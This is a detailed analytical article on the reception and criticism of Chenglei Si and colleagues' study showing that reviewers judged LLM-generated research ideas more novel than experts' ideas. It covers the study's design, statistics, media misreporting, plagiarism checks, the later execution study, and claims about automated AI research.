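# Reception and criticism of Chenglei Si's study of AI-generated research ideas

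## The study and what it found

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University, compared research ideas from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with ideas from human experts. Reviewers from the same field scored both without knowing which was which, and rated the model's ideas as more novel. Earlier studies of machine-generated ideas had mostly used a few human reviewers or other language models as judges, whereas Si and colleagues recruited 104 researchers and spent about a year on the study. The result drew wide coverage and much dispute, partly because people saw it as a step towards automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, from choosing ideas to running experiments.

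### The design

All the ideas concern prompting, a branch of natural language processing (NLP) concerned with finding better ways to word and sequence the instructions given to a language model. Si and colleagues chose it because prompting projects are quick and need little hardware, which would make it easier for researchers to carry out the ideas later. They set seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty (getting a model to report how confident it should be).

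Reviewers read proposals for experiments that no one had yet run. Each proposal followed a fixed template, with a problem statement, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. For example, a human expert's proposal on uncertainty was to split a long answer into parts, ask the model how confident it is in each, and merge the replies into one figure. It received an average overall score of 5.5 out of 10. An AI proposal on the same topic was to have the model solve a problem several ways, check each solution against the others, draw the agreements as a graph and compute confidence from the graph's shape. It received an average of 6.

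The study compared three conditions, with 49 proposals in each. The first contained human proposals, and the second contained the proposals that the study's AI program, its ideation agent, ranked highest. For the third, "human rerank", Si read the agent's output and picked the proposals he thought best, because he did not trust the agent's ranking and wanted to know how good its best work could be. Seventeen of his picks were also in the second condition, so the two AI conditions are overlapping samples from one pool and are not independent evidence.

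The human writers came from 26 institutions, and 36 of the 49 were PhD students. Each had ten days to write one proposal for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five highest-scoring proposals. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on the work, and most came up with a new idea for the study. Each writer chose a topic and the AI agent generated an idea on the same topic, so neither side could gain an advantage by picking a more fashionable one.

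An LLM then rewrote every human and AI proposal in the same academic style, because grammatical errors or casual phrasing might have revealed which ones people had written. Si checked that each human proposal kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart did no better than chance. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones.

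Seventy-nine reviewers, 24 of whom had also written a proposal, produced 298 reviews. Each proposal got two to four reviews, and every reviewer saw at least one human and one AI proposal. Reviewers scored proposals from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality, and gave a written reason for each score. The novelty score, or judged novelty, is the reviewer's view of whether an idea is creative, differs from existing work and brings fresh insight. Reviewers could search online and were told to count everything that had appeared before July 2024 as existing work. A novelty score of 5 meant the idea differed somewhat from earlier ones but "not enough to turn into a new paper", and a 6 meant it probably differed enough.

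### The ideation agent

The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Si and colleagues kept the agent simple and relied on generating many ideas, then searching them for the few good ones.

Given a topic, Claude first writes queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and follows up keywords and reference lists to collect up to 120 papers. It then scores each paper on its relevance, whether it reports experiments, and how likely it is to inspire a new project.

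Next, Claude writes 4,000 short ideas on the topic, in small batches. The prompt contains six sample ideas that the researchers condensed from published papers, and half of the time it also contains the titles and abstracts of ten retrieved papers. It also includes a running list of the titles so far, with an instruction not to repeat them, but Claude often repeats ideas anyway. A separate program therefore turns each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards any idea whose vector is too close to another's (a cosine similarity above 0.8). About 200 of the 4,000 remain.

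Claude expands the remaining ideas into full proposals. It then drops about 1% of them because a retrieved paper already contains the idea, the plan is inconsistent, or the work is not feasible for a typical academic lab.

The agent must then choose the best proposals. Si and colleagues found that Claude was bad at scoring papers but better at choosing between two. They tested it on pairs of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, where one of each pair had been accepted and the other had not. Claude picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. The agent therefore runs a Swiss-system tournament, a format used in chess. In each of five rounds, it pairs proposals with similar scores so far and gives the winner a point. Losing proposals stay in, so two strong ones that meet early can both finish high. When the researchers ranked 1,200 ICLR submissions this way,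 the top ten had an average review score of 6.42 and the bottom ten 4.69, although they had chosen five rounds because that number worked best on those same papers.

In an October 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si said that generating 4,000 ideas cost a couple of thousand dollars, and that the study's total model fees were slightly more than the roughly $30,000 paid to human participants.

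### The scores and the three tests

Averaged over all reviews, the scores came out as follows.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human | AI | AI with human rerank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The agent's own picks scored 0.80 points higher on novelty than the human proposals, a little under half a standard deviation. By the form's definitions, the average AI proposal fell between having too little novelty for a new paper and probably having enough, which is some way from a breakthrough.

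Si and colleagues tested the gap in three ways because the reviews are not independent. The simplest test treats each review as a separate data point, with 119 for the human proposals and 109 for each AI condition. (These add up to more than 298, probably because reviews of proposals in both AI conditions count twice.) But three people who read the same unusually original proposal will all tend to score it highly, so their reviews carry less information than three reviews of different proposals. The test by idea therefore averages each proposal's reviews first, which leaves 49 data points per condition. The mean novelty scores are then 4.86 for the human proposals and 5.62 and 5.78 for the two AI conditions.

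The test by reviewer accounts for differences in how harshly reviewers score. As the reviews came in, Si noticed that some reviewers gave low marks to everything, while others were generous throughout. If the generous ones had happened to receive more AI proposals, the AI average would have been inflated. The test therefore takes each reviewer's average for AI proposals and subtracts the same reviewer's average for human ones. On novelty, the AI proposals picked by the agent scored 0.94 points higher than the human ones across 70 reviewers, and those picked by Si scored 0.86 points higher across 65 reviewers.

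All three tests correct for the number of comparisons, because with enough comparisons some differences will look significant by chance. Novelty is the only score on which both AI conditions significantly beat the human proposals in every test. The excitement results were also significant, except for the agent's own picks in the test by idea (p = 0.08). Si told The Cognitive Revolution that he and his adviser had agreed to drop any conclusion that failed even one test, so the paper's main claim concerns novelty alone. The novelty result also holds in a statistical model that accounts for differences between ideas, reviewers and topics together, with an advantage of 0.76 points for the agent's picks and 0.90 for Si's.

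The other scores are weaker evidence than some accounts suggest. The AI proposals scored lower than the human ones on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but the difference was not significant in any of the three tests. Si and colleagues call the AI ideas "slightly weaker on feasibility" in the abstract, but say in the body of the paper that their study was too small to settle the matter. The AI proposals picked by the agent scored barely higher overall than the human-written proposals. Those picked by a human expert ("human rerank") scored 5.34 overall, significantly higher than the human-written proposals when tested by review and by reviewer, but not by idea (p = 0.06).

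Si also said in the interview that nine of the ten highest-scoring proposals overall came from the AI. If he pooled all three conditions, AI proposals made up nearly two thirds of the pool, so chance alone would already put six or seven in the top ten.

### "Judged more novel" and "more novel"

In the abstract, Si and colleagues wrote that LLM ideas "are judged as more novel" than those of experts. Announcing the study on X, Si left out "judged" and wrote that the ideas "are more novel". The scores directly support the first statement, which reports what reviewers thought after about half an hour with each proposal. The second statement means that the AI ideas differ more from anything already published. Reviewers can get that wrong, and more often for one side, for instance if AI proposals tend to resemble papers the reviewers have not read. Si and colleagues also left out the reviewers'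 judgment in several places in the paper. They wrote in the discussion of related work that LLM ideas "can be more novel than experts", and in an appendix caption they gave the main conclusion as "AI ideas being more novel than human ideas".

New Atlas repeated the stronger wording in both the headline and text of *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts*, which included Si's posts. The text of The Decoder's *AI-generated research ideas are more novel, but there is a catch* was more careful, calling the ideas "considered more novel", but it got the model wrong. It reported that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B had generated the ideas and that the researchers had not tested more advanced models. The mistake probably came from a sample proposal in the paper, which names those three models and was used to show the writers and the agent the expected format. Readers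 of The Decoder would have thought the result was about an older generation of models, when the study had used one of the strongest models of mid-2024.

In *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported the model and scores correctly. It called the participants machine learning engineers, but only one of the 49 writers and one of the 79 reviewers held that job. It also concluded that AI can set research directions "that rival those set by humans", which goes further than the study did, since the reviewers scored plans, not the results of carrying them out.

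Academic writing has mostly kept to the cautious version of the finding. The abstract of *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which ICLR published in 2025, still uses the phrase "judged as more novel". *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites the study for ideas "perceived as highly novel", but adds that they are often less feasible than human ones. The 2024 tests did not establish that difference in feasibility.

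### From novel ideas to faster research

Si told The Cognitive Revolution that he was drawn to the subject partly by work on AI systems that improve themselves. The host, Nathan Labenz, introduced the ability to generate good research ideas as a precursor to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research and so its own improvement. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) treats Si's work as a chain of questions, from whether LLMs can match experts' ideas to whether the ideas judged better lead to better research. Inferring faster research from the 2024 scores requires at least five premises, and even if the scores are sound, the inference fails if any of those premises is false.

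1. The human proposals were a fair sample of what experts can do, so that scoring above them means something.
2. A higher novelty score means that an idea really is newer, even though reviewers in the study often disagreed about which proposals were good.
3. Proposals that look good on paper turn out well when someone carries them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers do this, and the scores of the AI proposals fell significantly more than those of the human ones.
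4. An agent can keep supplying distinct ideas, despite the repetition in its output, and someone or something can pick out the good ones at a reasonable cost.
5. A shortage of good ideas is what holds research back, in other fields as well as in prompting. Where the slow part is running experiments or checking results, a better supply of ideas brings little extra speed.

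## Whether the experts' ideas were a fair comparison

The AI ideas' advantage in novelty means little if the human proposals were weak. Many readers objected that the experts had not submitted their best ideas, and Si told The Cognitive Revolution that this was "totally true". Critics could also point to advantages on the AI side, such as longer proposals and a much larger pool of ideas to choose from.

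### What the writers submitted

Si and colleagues surveyed the writers after the study. Thirty-seven of the 49 had thought of their idea on the spot, and the other 12 already had theirs. Each writer also ranked the idea against past ideas they had worked on. On average, they placed it in the top 43%, and Si and colleagues concluded that these were probably median ideas for their writers.

The writers had little reason to submit better ideas. The $300 fee was decent pay for an average of 5.5 hours' work, but a writer with an especially promising idea would usually do better to save it for their own paper. Five of the 49 writers received a $1,000 bonus, so a writer with average chances could expect about $100 from it. The ten-day limit also left little time to test an idea and replace it with a better one.

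The survey probably makes the ideas look slightly worse than they were. The writers compared them with ideas they had gone on to work on, and researchers usually drop many ideas before that stage, so an idea just above the middle of that group is better than a typical idea. The ratings are also rough, because someone who had spent an afternoon on a proposal had to guess how it would compare with finished projects.

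The experts who wrote ideas for the study were qualified to propose a prompting project, but hardly any were senior researchers. They included 36 PhD students, nine master's students, an undergraduate, a postdoc, a research scientist and a machine learning engineer. The median writer had ten papers and 125 citations.

New Atlas, by contrast, opened its article by saying that AI ideas were more original and exciting "than the best of ours", and ended it with the score "AI: 1, humans: 0". The article reported the fee and the bonus but not the survey. It also reproduced a post in which Si called the participants "some of the best people in the field".

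Three weeks after that post, Si told The Cognitive Revolution that the human side was "really average PhD level rather than top PhD level". He said he had wanted that baseline because matching someone like Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper, was too high a bar for the models of the time. The study is a reasonably fair test of whether an AI agent can match what a PhD student comes up with at short notice, but it did not test AI against the best human ideas.

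### How much better ideas might have scored

Nobody knows how the writers' best ideas would have done, but a rough calculation illustrates how much better they might have been. If the quality of a researcher's ideas follows a normal curve, with most ideas near the middle and few at the extremes, moving from the top 43% to the top 10% is a gain of about 1.1 standard deviations, the usual measure of spread.

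When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each human proposal, the novelty scores had a standard deviation of 1.26 points, so a gain of 1.1 standard deviations is about 1.4 points. The proposals picked by the agent led by only 0.76 points, so that gain would have put the human proposals about 0.6 points ahead. On this calculation, ideas from the writers' top 22% would have been enough to tie.

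This overstates the case, because much of the 1.26 comes from the reviewers rather than the ideas. Each proposal had only a few reviews, so its average depended heavily on who read it. The study's statistical model separates the two sources of variation and gives a standard deviation between ideas of about 0.64 points. With that figure, moving to the top 10% adds about 0.7 points, nearly the whole AI lead.

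The survey also asked about the ideas' overall quality rather than their novelty. Reviewers' overall and novelty scores had a correlation of 0.725, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. If that correlation also holds for a writer's better and worse ideas, only about three quarters of the gain would appear in the novelty scores.

| Assumption | Gain in novelty from top 43% to top 10% | Result |
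|---|---|---|
| All the spread in scores reflects the ideas | 1.39 | Humans lead by 0.63 |
| Only the model's estimate of differences between ideas counts | 0.71 | AI leads by 0.05 |
| As above, and better ideas are only partly more novel | 0.51 | AI leads by 0.25 |

Even the last row involves guesswork, because the figures describe differences between ideas from different people, which may be larger or smaller than the differences among one person's ideas. Researchers may also value an idea mainly because they expect it to work. One reviewer wrote of a human proposal that it would not be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work", and Si and colleagues found that human ideas sometimes focused more on feasibility and effectiveness than on novelty. If the writers' favourite past ideas were of that kind, submitting them would have raised the effectiveness scores more than the novelty scores.

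The best-ideas objection could therefore account for most of the AI lead, or all of it, but the survey cannot show that it does.

### How the AI proposals were chosen

Each person wrote one proposal, whereas the agent produced about 200 distinct ideas on each of the seven topics, or about 1,400 in total. Its ranker chose 49 of them, about one in 29. Si and colleagues removed only one of the 50 human proposals they collected, because it was essentially a paraphrase of a published abstract.

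Generating a large pool of ideas helps only if the agent can pick out the good ones, and its ranker did this poorly. When tested on the study's own proposals, the ranker matched the reviewers' judgments 53.3% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. This test may understate the ranker's ability, because it had already ranked many of the AI proposals at the top, and the test didn't include the weakest ideas in the pool. Still, the agent's picks were probably closer to a random draw from the 1,400 ideas than to the best 49.

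Si also read through the whole pool and picked ideas himself, without looking at the agent's ranking. His picks averaged only 0.16 points higher on novelty than the agent's. If a careful expert could add so little, selection is unlikely to explain a lead of 0.76 points. Selection mattered more for the overall score, where his picks were about half a point ahead of the agent's.

Whether selection is unfair is also debatable. Si told The Cognitive Revolution that each distinct AI idea cost a couple of dollars, and even at $10 each, a lab could buy 30 for the price of one human proposal. A large pool is therefore an advantage of AI for a lab deciding where to get its ideas. It does distort a comparison of how novel typical AI and human ideas are, though apparently not by much.

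Dan Weld, chief scientist of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research organisation, had the opposite complaint. In *AI hypotheses lag human ones when put to the test*, a news report on the 2025 follow-up, he objected that the study had relied on a single language model working from a broad body of research. He would have used several AI tools to search highly cited work by prominent specialists. Weld has a point, because Si and colleagues deliberately kept the agent simple, and the scores therefore don't establish the limit of what AI could do even in 2024. Nobody has measured whether the experts or the AI fell further short of their best.

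### Length, Si's role and the field

The AI proposals were almost a third longer than the human ones. Si and colleagues knew that extra examples and implementation details can make a proposal look better, which is partly why they gave everyone a template. But the program that rewrote the proposals in a common style had instructions not to add or remove content, so the difference in length remained.

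Length is unlikely to explain the whole novelty gap, but it could explain part of it. Reviewers who were impressed by length should have given the AI proposals higher scores in general, yet the agent's picks scored lower than the human proposals on feasibility and barely higher overall. Reviewers also complained that AI proposals were vague about how to carry out the work, so the extra words did not always add useful detail. The study's statistical model leaves out length. Some human proposals ran to 1,700 words and some AI ones to only about 700, so it would have been possible to compare proposals of similar length.

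Si's own part in the study drew less suspicion than it might have, perhaps because he and his co-authors disclosed their expectations. Before the results came in, Si expected the AI ideas to do better, while Yang and Hashimoto expected no difference. Si also manually reranked the AI ideas and checked the rewritten human proposals. But his reranking cannot have affected the condition that used the agent's own ranking, in which the AI ideas still scored higher on novelty. The reviewing was also blind.

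The human rerank condition also compares AI proposals that an expert picked from a large pool with human proposals that nobody picked. This weakness would remain even if a neutral expert had done the picking. AI proposals scored significantly higher overall only in this condition, so the claim that AI ideas were better overall, and not just more novel, depends on the less even of the two comparisons.

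The restriction to prompting may have held the human writers back as well. In the survey, they compared their proposals with all their past projects, and some of them had probably done their best work in another area. Prompting may also suit a language model unusually well. One of the agent's raw ideas, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", is to have a model imagine that it is several experts at once, give each expert's answer with a confidence score, and then to calculate the uncertainty from the spread of scores. A researcher could test that in an afternoon by typing in the instructions. A new idea in chemistry has to satisfy many more physical constraints before it is worth an experiment.

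On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz called the attacks on the study's methods somewhat unfair, but was more persuaded by the objection that a result about prompting might not carry over to the harder sciences. Si and colleagues also wrote that other fields could produce different conclusions. The study's narrow focus does little to weaken the comparison within prompting, but it provides no evidence about other fields.

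### The planned comparison with published papers

To answer the best-ideas objection, Si and colleagues planned to compare the agent's ideas with papers accepted at EMNLP 2024, a leading NLP conference. In July 2024 they used the agent to generate ideas on 23 topics from the conference's call for papers, and stored them. After the accepted papers were released in October, they would compare the quality of the ideas and papers, and check how many of the ideas overlapped with papers on the same topics. They registered the analysis in advance, which made it harder to change the method after seeing the results.

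Accepted papers would have been a much tougher standard, because researchers had thought the ideas worth months of work and conference reviewers had then chosen among the results. The comparison would have had its own problems, since the study's reviewers might have recognised a published paper, and a finished project has usually improved on the original idea. But both the human and the AI ideas would have gone through selection.

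A search found no published result from the EMNLP comparison. In October 2024 Si told The Cognitive Revolution that the team was still thinking about doing it. ICLR published the study, so it evidently did not consider the modest human baseline disqualifying. The abstract published there does not mention EMNLP. The 2025 follow-up by Si and colleagues reused proposals from the original study, so it did not test stronger human ideas either.

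The closest substitute is a test of a different AI system. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) compared 402 of the system's higher-ranked ideas with ideas taken from papers submitted to ICLR 2025. A language model placed the AI ideas below those from accepted papers and above those from rejected ones. This fits the suspicion that AI would have struggled against the best human work, but language-model judges had agreed poorly with human experts in Si and colleagues' study.

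The overlap check would have been harder to interpret, because a low overlap with EMNLP papers would have been compatible with the AI ideas being better than the accepted ones or much worse. *HindSight* (2026) describes a similar test that gives an AI system only the literature from before a cutoff date and compares its ideas with papers published later. Ideas score highly if they closely match influential later papers and zero if they match nothing. Ideas that a language model had rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper, with a correlation of −0.29. An idea without a match may be one that nobody else would have thought of, or one that other researchers considered and rejected. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, treats recovering a published idea and being judged novel by experts as measures of different things.

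## Whether reviewers' scores show that an idea is new or good

The 2024 scores show how new the proposals seemed to reviewers, but not whether the ideas were already in earlier papers or would lead to good research. Gupta and Pruthi have since searched earlier papers for the methods in AI proposals, and Si and colleagues have had researchers carry out some of the proposals.

### How far the reviewers agreed

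To measure reviewer agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each proposal's reviewers in half. They used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of proposals, checked how often the other half sorted them the same way, and averaged the result over 20 splits. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gave 66.0% in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, another leading machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions on language models. Si and colleagues think agreement was lower in their study mainly because a proposal has no experimental results to judge. The small number of reviews probably matters too, since each proposal had two to four reviewers and each half was therefore only one or two people.

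In the study's statistical model, differences between proposals account for only about a seventh of the variation in individual novelty scores, while differences in how generously reviewers score account for about twice as much.

Averages over many proposals are more reliable than individual scores. If reviewers' errors are random, they raise some scores and lower others in both conditions, and mostly cancel out. With 49 proposals in each condition, random error would typically shift the gap in average novelty by about 0.27 points, so it is unlikely to have produced the AI proposals' 0.76-point lead on its own.

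A bias that most reviewers share could have produced the higher novelty scores for AI ideas. For example, reviewers may tend to find an unfamiliar technical phrase more original than a plain description of the same method. If AI proposals contain more of these phrases, almost every reviewer would score them slightly higher. Recruiting more reviewers would not help, because the new ones would have the same bias, and the gap would pass all three of the study's significance tests.

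### Whether the ideas were already in the literature

In Si's study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why a proposal was not novel. But the reviewers also had other scores to give and spent only about half an hour on each proposal. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to presume that AI-generated research documents were copied and to look for the sources.

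The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with Si's published code, on 12 topics that matched the experts' specialities. Four were the AI proposals that Si and colleagues had printed in full as examples. The remaining ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a program that also runs experiments and writes them up. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (the method corresponds step by step to one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check.

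The source authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. These were seven of the 36 new proposals, two of Si's four examples and three of the ten AI Scientist papers. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors in six more cases, which would bring the total to 36%. The authors who replied lowered six other scores to 2 or 3, so they upheld two thirds of the claims they judged. If two thirds of the six unconfirmed cases are also sound, the rate is about 32%.

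One of Si's examples, the AI proposal "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" described earlier, received a 5. The experts matched it to *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023), which had appeared more than a year before Si's study.

| Step | The AI proposal | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have the model solve the problem several times, with different prompts | Have the model answer the question several times |
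| 2 | Ask the model how well each pair of solutions support each other | Score how similar each pair of answers is, using shared words or a small language classifier |
| 3 | Build a "resonance graph" that links the solutions | Build a weighted graph that links the answers |
| 4 | Compute a score from how connected and central the solutions are | Compute a score from the graph's eigenvalues |
| 5 | Convert the score into a calibrated uncertainty | Leave calibration to existing methods |

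The score in the fourth step roughly counts how many different meanings the answers have, and a higher score means the model is less certain. Lin and colleagues turn the similarities into a matrix called the graph Laplacian, find its eigenvalues λ, and add up max(0, 1 − λ) for each one. The total is 1 if every answer means the same thing, and it equals the number of answers if they are all unrelated. In one of their examples, a model is asked which city Zeus was the patron god of and answers "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". These answers have two different meanings, so the score should be close to 2.

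The AI proposal's central idea, estimating uncertainty from a graph of agreement between sampled answers, was already in the 2023 paper, whose authors confirmed the match. The proposal differs in that it compares whole lines of reasoning, has the language model itself judge the pairs, and adds a calibration step.

All three of Si's reviewers gave this proposal a 6 for novelty, probably enough for a new paper. Their shared score was probably too high. One reviewer searched for prior work and found none with the idea of "constructing resonance graph" and using its properties to estimate uncertainty. Lin and colleagues call the same object a "weighted adjacency matrix", so a search for the proposal's own terms could easily have missed their paper.

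Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. A simpler explanation is that a model instructed to produce something new will often describe a familiar method in new words. The overlap with existing work shows that the idea was not new, but it does not show how the model arrived at it.

The ideation agent's check for copying is also weak. Gupta and Pruthi had OpenAI's GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. Claude, searching Semantic Scholar much as the agent does, detected 51.3% of them. It detected 88.8% when it was also given the source paper, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the right paper. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 it was tested on.

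The study's instructions favoured finding copying. They stated the hypothesis, recommended suspicion as "the correct mindset", and let each expert pick three of five proposals, so experts could choose the most suspicious ones. Checking with the source authors corrects for some of this, although they may also be inclined to see their own work in someone else's.

A bigger problem is that nobody ran the same search on the human proposals. If 24% of the AI proposals should have received a 3 for novelty instead of a 6, correcting them would lower the AI average by about 0.7 points, nearly the whole lead. But if human proposals overlapped with earlier work just as often, correcting both sets would leave the lead unchanged. Some human proposals did come close to existing work. A reviewer wrote that one of them only added one step to program-of-thought, a known method.

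*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often people repeat earlier work. It found that 3.4% of human papers repeated the approach of an earlier paper and 3.0% repeated its research plan, many times the rates for AI proposals. The human rates are higher partly because research groups publish follow-ups to their own work, which is weak evidence about proposals written at short notice. Still, it is unsafe to assume that people repeat earlier work less often than AI does.

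*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) concludes that more elaborate AI systems can reduce plagiarism, based on novelty scores from six experts, without a direct check against earlier papers. Experts also gave the Semantic Resonance proposal good novelty scores, so such scores are weak evidence that an idea is original.

*AI hypotheses lag human ones when put to the test*, a September 2025 news article in *Science*, misreported the copying study's scores. It said that only two of the 50 documents were mostly novel and none completely novel, but 14 received a 2, which the scoring guide defines as "mostly novel", and two received a 1, for completely novel. The error seems to come from misreading a table with one column for all scores and another for scores the source authors had verified. Gupta and Pruthi sought verification only for documents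 that first scored 4 or 5, so the second column contains almost no low scores. The article's other figures, a third plagiarised and another third partly borrowed, match the column for all scores.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si and colleagues designed the execution study to find out whether proposals that score well lead to good research. They recruited 43 researchers, let them choose their preferred topics, and randomly assigned each a proposal on one of those topics without revealing its source. Nineteen received human proposals and 24 received AI ones. The researchers had three months, spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method, and they submitted their code and a four-page paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, 19 of whom had also reviewed proposals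 in 2024, then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human: proposal | Human: carried out | AI: proposal | AI: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more between ideation and execution for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas' novelty score fell by 1.05 points, compared with 0.01 for the human ideas, and their overall score fell by 1.98, compared with 0.63.

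The human ideas ended up ahead on every score, but this result is less certain. Their lead is significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality when each review counts separately, but not on any score when each idea counts once. In the first study, Si dropped any conclusion that failed one of the tests, and by that standard the claim that human ideas led to better research fails too. The headline in *Science*, that AI hypotheses "lag" human ones, is therefore too strong. Neither group's ideas did well in absolute terms, since an overall score of 4 meant rejection from a major conference.

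The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is the most informative change, because carrying out an idea does not affect whether someone has already published it. Reviewers counted papers up to December 2024 as existing work, five months later than in the first study, but this probably does not explain the fall, since the same cutoff applied to the human ideas, whose novelty scores barely moved. More likely, the code and results made it easier to see what each method did. Si told *Science* that reviewers who see only the idea can "get fooled by how exciting certain words sound" when the method is a new phrasing of a known technique. This fits the Semantic Resonance case, and because reviewers can share this bias, checking whether they agree would not reveal it.

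The other scores fell partly because the reviewers had results to judge. In 2024, some had scored proposals assuming the method would work. In 2025, a reviewer could point out that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned before.

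Reviewers' scores before the ideas were executed were also poor predictors of the scores afterward. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between the two was −0.02 for novelty and −0.09 for the overall score. Among the human ideas, it was −0.08 for novelty and 0.16 for the overall score. These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas, but they give a lab little reason to trust reviewers' scores when choosing between proposals.

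### Other explanations for the fall

Researchers spent 94 hours on average carrying out the AI ideas, compared with 113 for the human ideas, so they might have done a worse job on the AI ideas. But reviewers rated the code equally good for both, and the papers almost equally faithful to the original proposals.

Si and colleagues also changed six of the AI ideas, replacing the planned human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money. They did not do this to any human idea. One of the six, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had earned high excitement scores partly because native speakers would judge the output, and a later reviewer criticised its lack of human evaluation. However, when the researchers excluded all six, the AI ideas' average scores fell by slightly more.

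The effect of dropouts is harder to assess. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, one because the idea was too vague and the others for personal reasons. If people are more likely to abandon projects that are going badly, and more AI projects were going badly, the dropouts would have made the AI ideas look better than they were. They would have exaggerated the fall in the AI ideas' scores only if people tended to abandon the AI projects that were going well, which seems less likely.

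Chance also explains part of the change in scores after execution. The AI ideas in the execution study started with an average expected effectiveness score of 6.00, while the full AI conditions in the first study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas started at 4.83, below their full group's average of 5.10. Some of these differences must have come from lucky or unlucky draws of reviewers, so new reviewers would be expected to bring both sets of scores back towards the full groups' averages.

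Si and colleagues published no estimate of this effect, but their averages allow a rough one. If these ideas' average scores differed from those of their full groups only by luck, the AI ideas would lose 0.48 points on effectiveness and the human ideas would gain 0.27. The AI ideas would therefore lose 0.75 points relative to the human ones even if nothing was wrong with them, but they actually lost 1.83. The table repeats the calculation for the other scores, using the midpoint of the two AI conditions as the AI average.

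| Score | Extra fall for AI ideas | Part that luck could explain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Excitement | 1.84 | 0.49 | 27% |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.40 | 30% |

If all 24 AI ideas came from the agent's own picks, the shares are larger but still below half for every score. Luck may therefore explain a substantial part of the fall in expected effectiveness, but very little of the fall in novelty.

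The execution study is the best available evidence on whether the ideas led to good research, but it still relies on the opinions of reviewers who spent under an hour per paper. Jevin West, a data scientist at the University of Washington, told *Science* that novelty is best judged in hindsight, after years of citations. Citations would show which ideas other researchers found useful, although they also depend on who wrote the paper and how fashionable the topic was. Several participants have developed their projects into papers, so it may become possible to compare a few of the ideas by their citations.

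## What the study was taken to show about automated research

On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz connected the study to an intelligence explosion, suggesting that many copies of an AI researcher might make AI research ten or even a thousand times more productive. Si found the idea exciting too. He had read *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series in which Leopold Aschenbrenner expected an automated Alec Radford by around 2028. Si's adviser, Hashimoto, warned him that "intelligence explosion" would sound too aggressive in academia. The paper makes a smaller claim, that generating ideas is the first step of research and a "litmus test" for agents that might work on their own.

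Labenz compared the result to a Rorschach test, because people who already expected rapid progress saw a milestone while sceptics criticised the methods. He thought models of that generation could sometimes produce worthwhile new ideas with a lot of engineering, but did not yet make frontier research much easier to scale. He bet that a system like Si's would get much stronger results "quite soon" if it ran on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

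The argument that AI could speed up research depends more on the number of ideas than on their average quality. An AI system can write thousands of ideas for little money, so a lab might find a few excellent ones even if most are poor. Si compared this to AI coding, where generating more solutions raises the chance that one is correct. But extra attempts help only if they differ and there is a way to identify the good ones. Programmers can run tests on code, but in 2024 Si had no equivalent for research ideas.

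### Whether AI can supply enough different ideas

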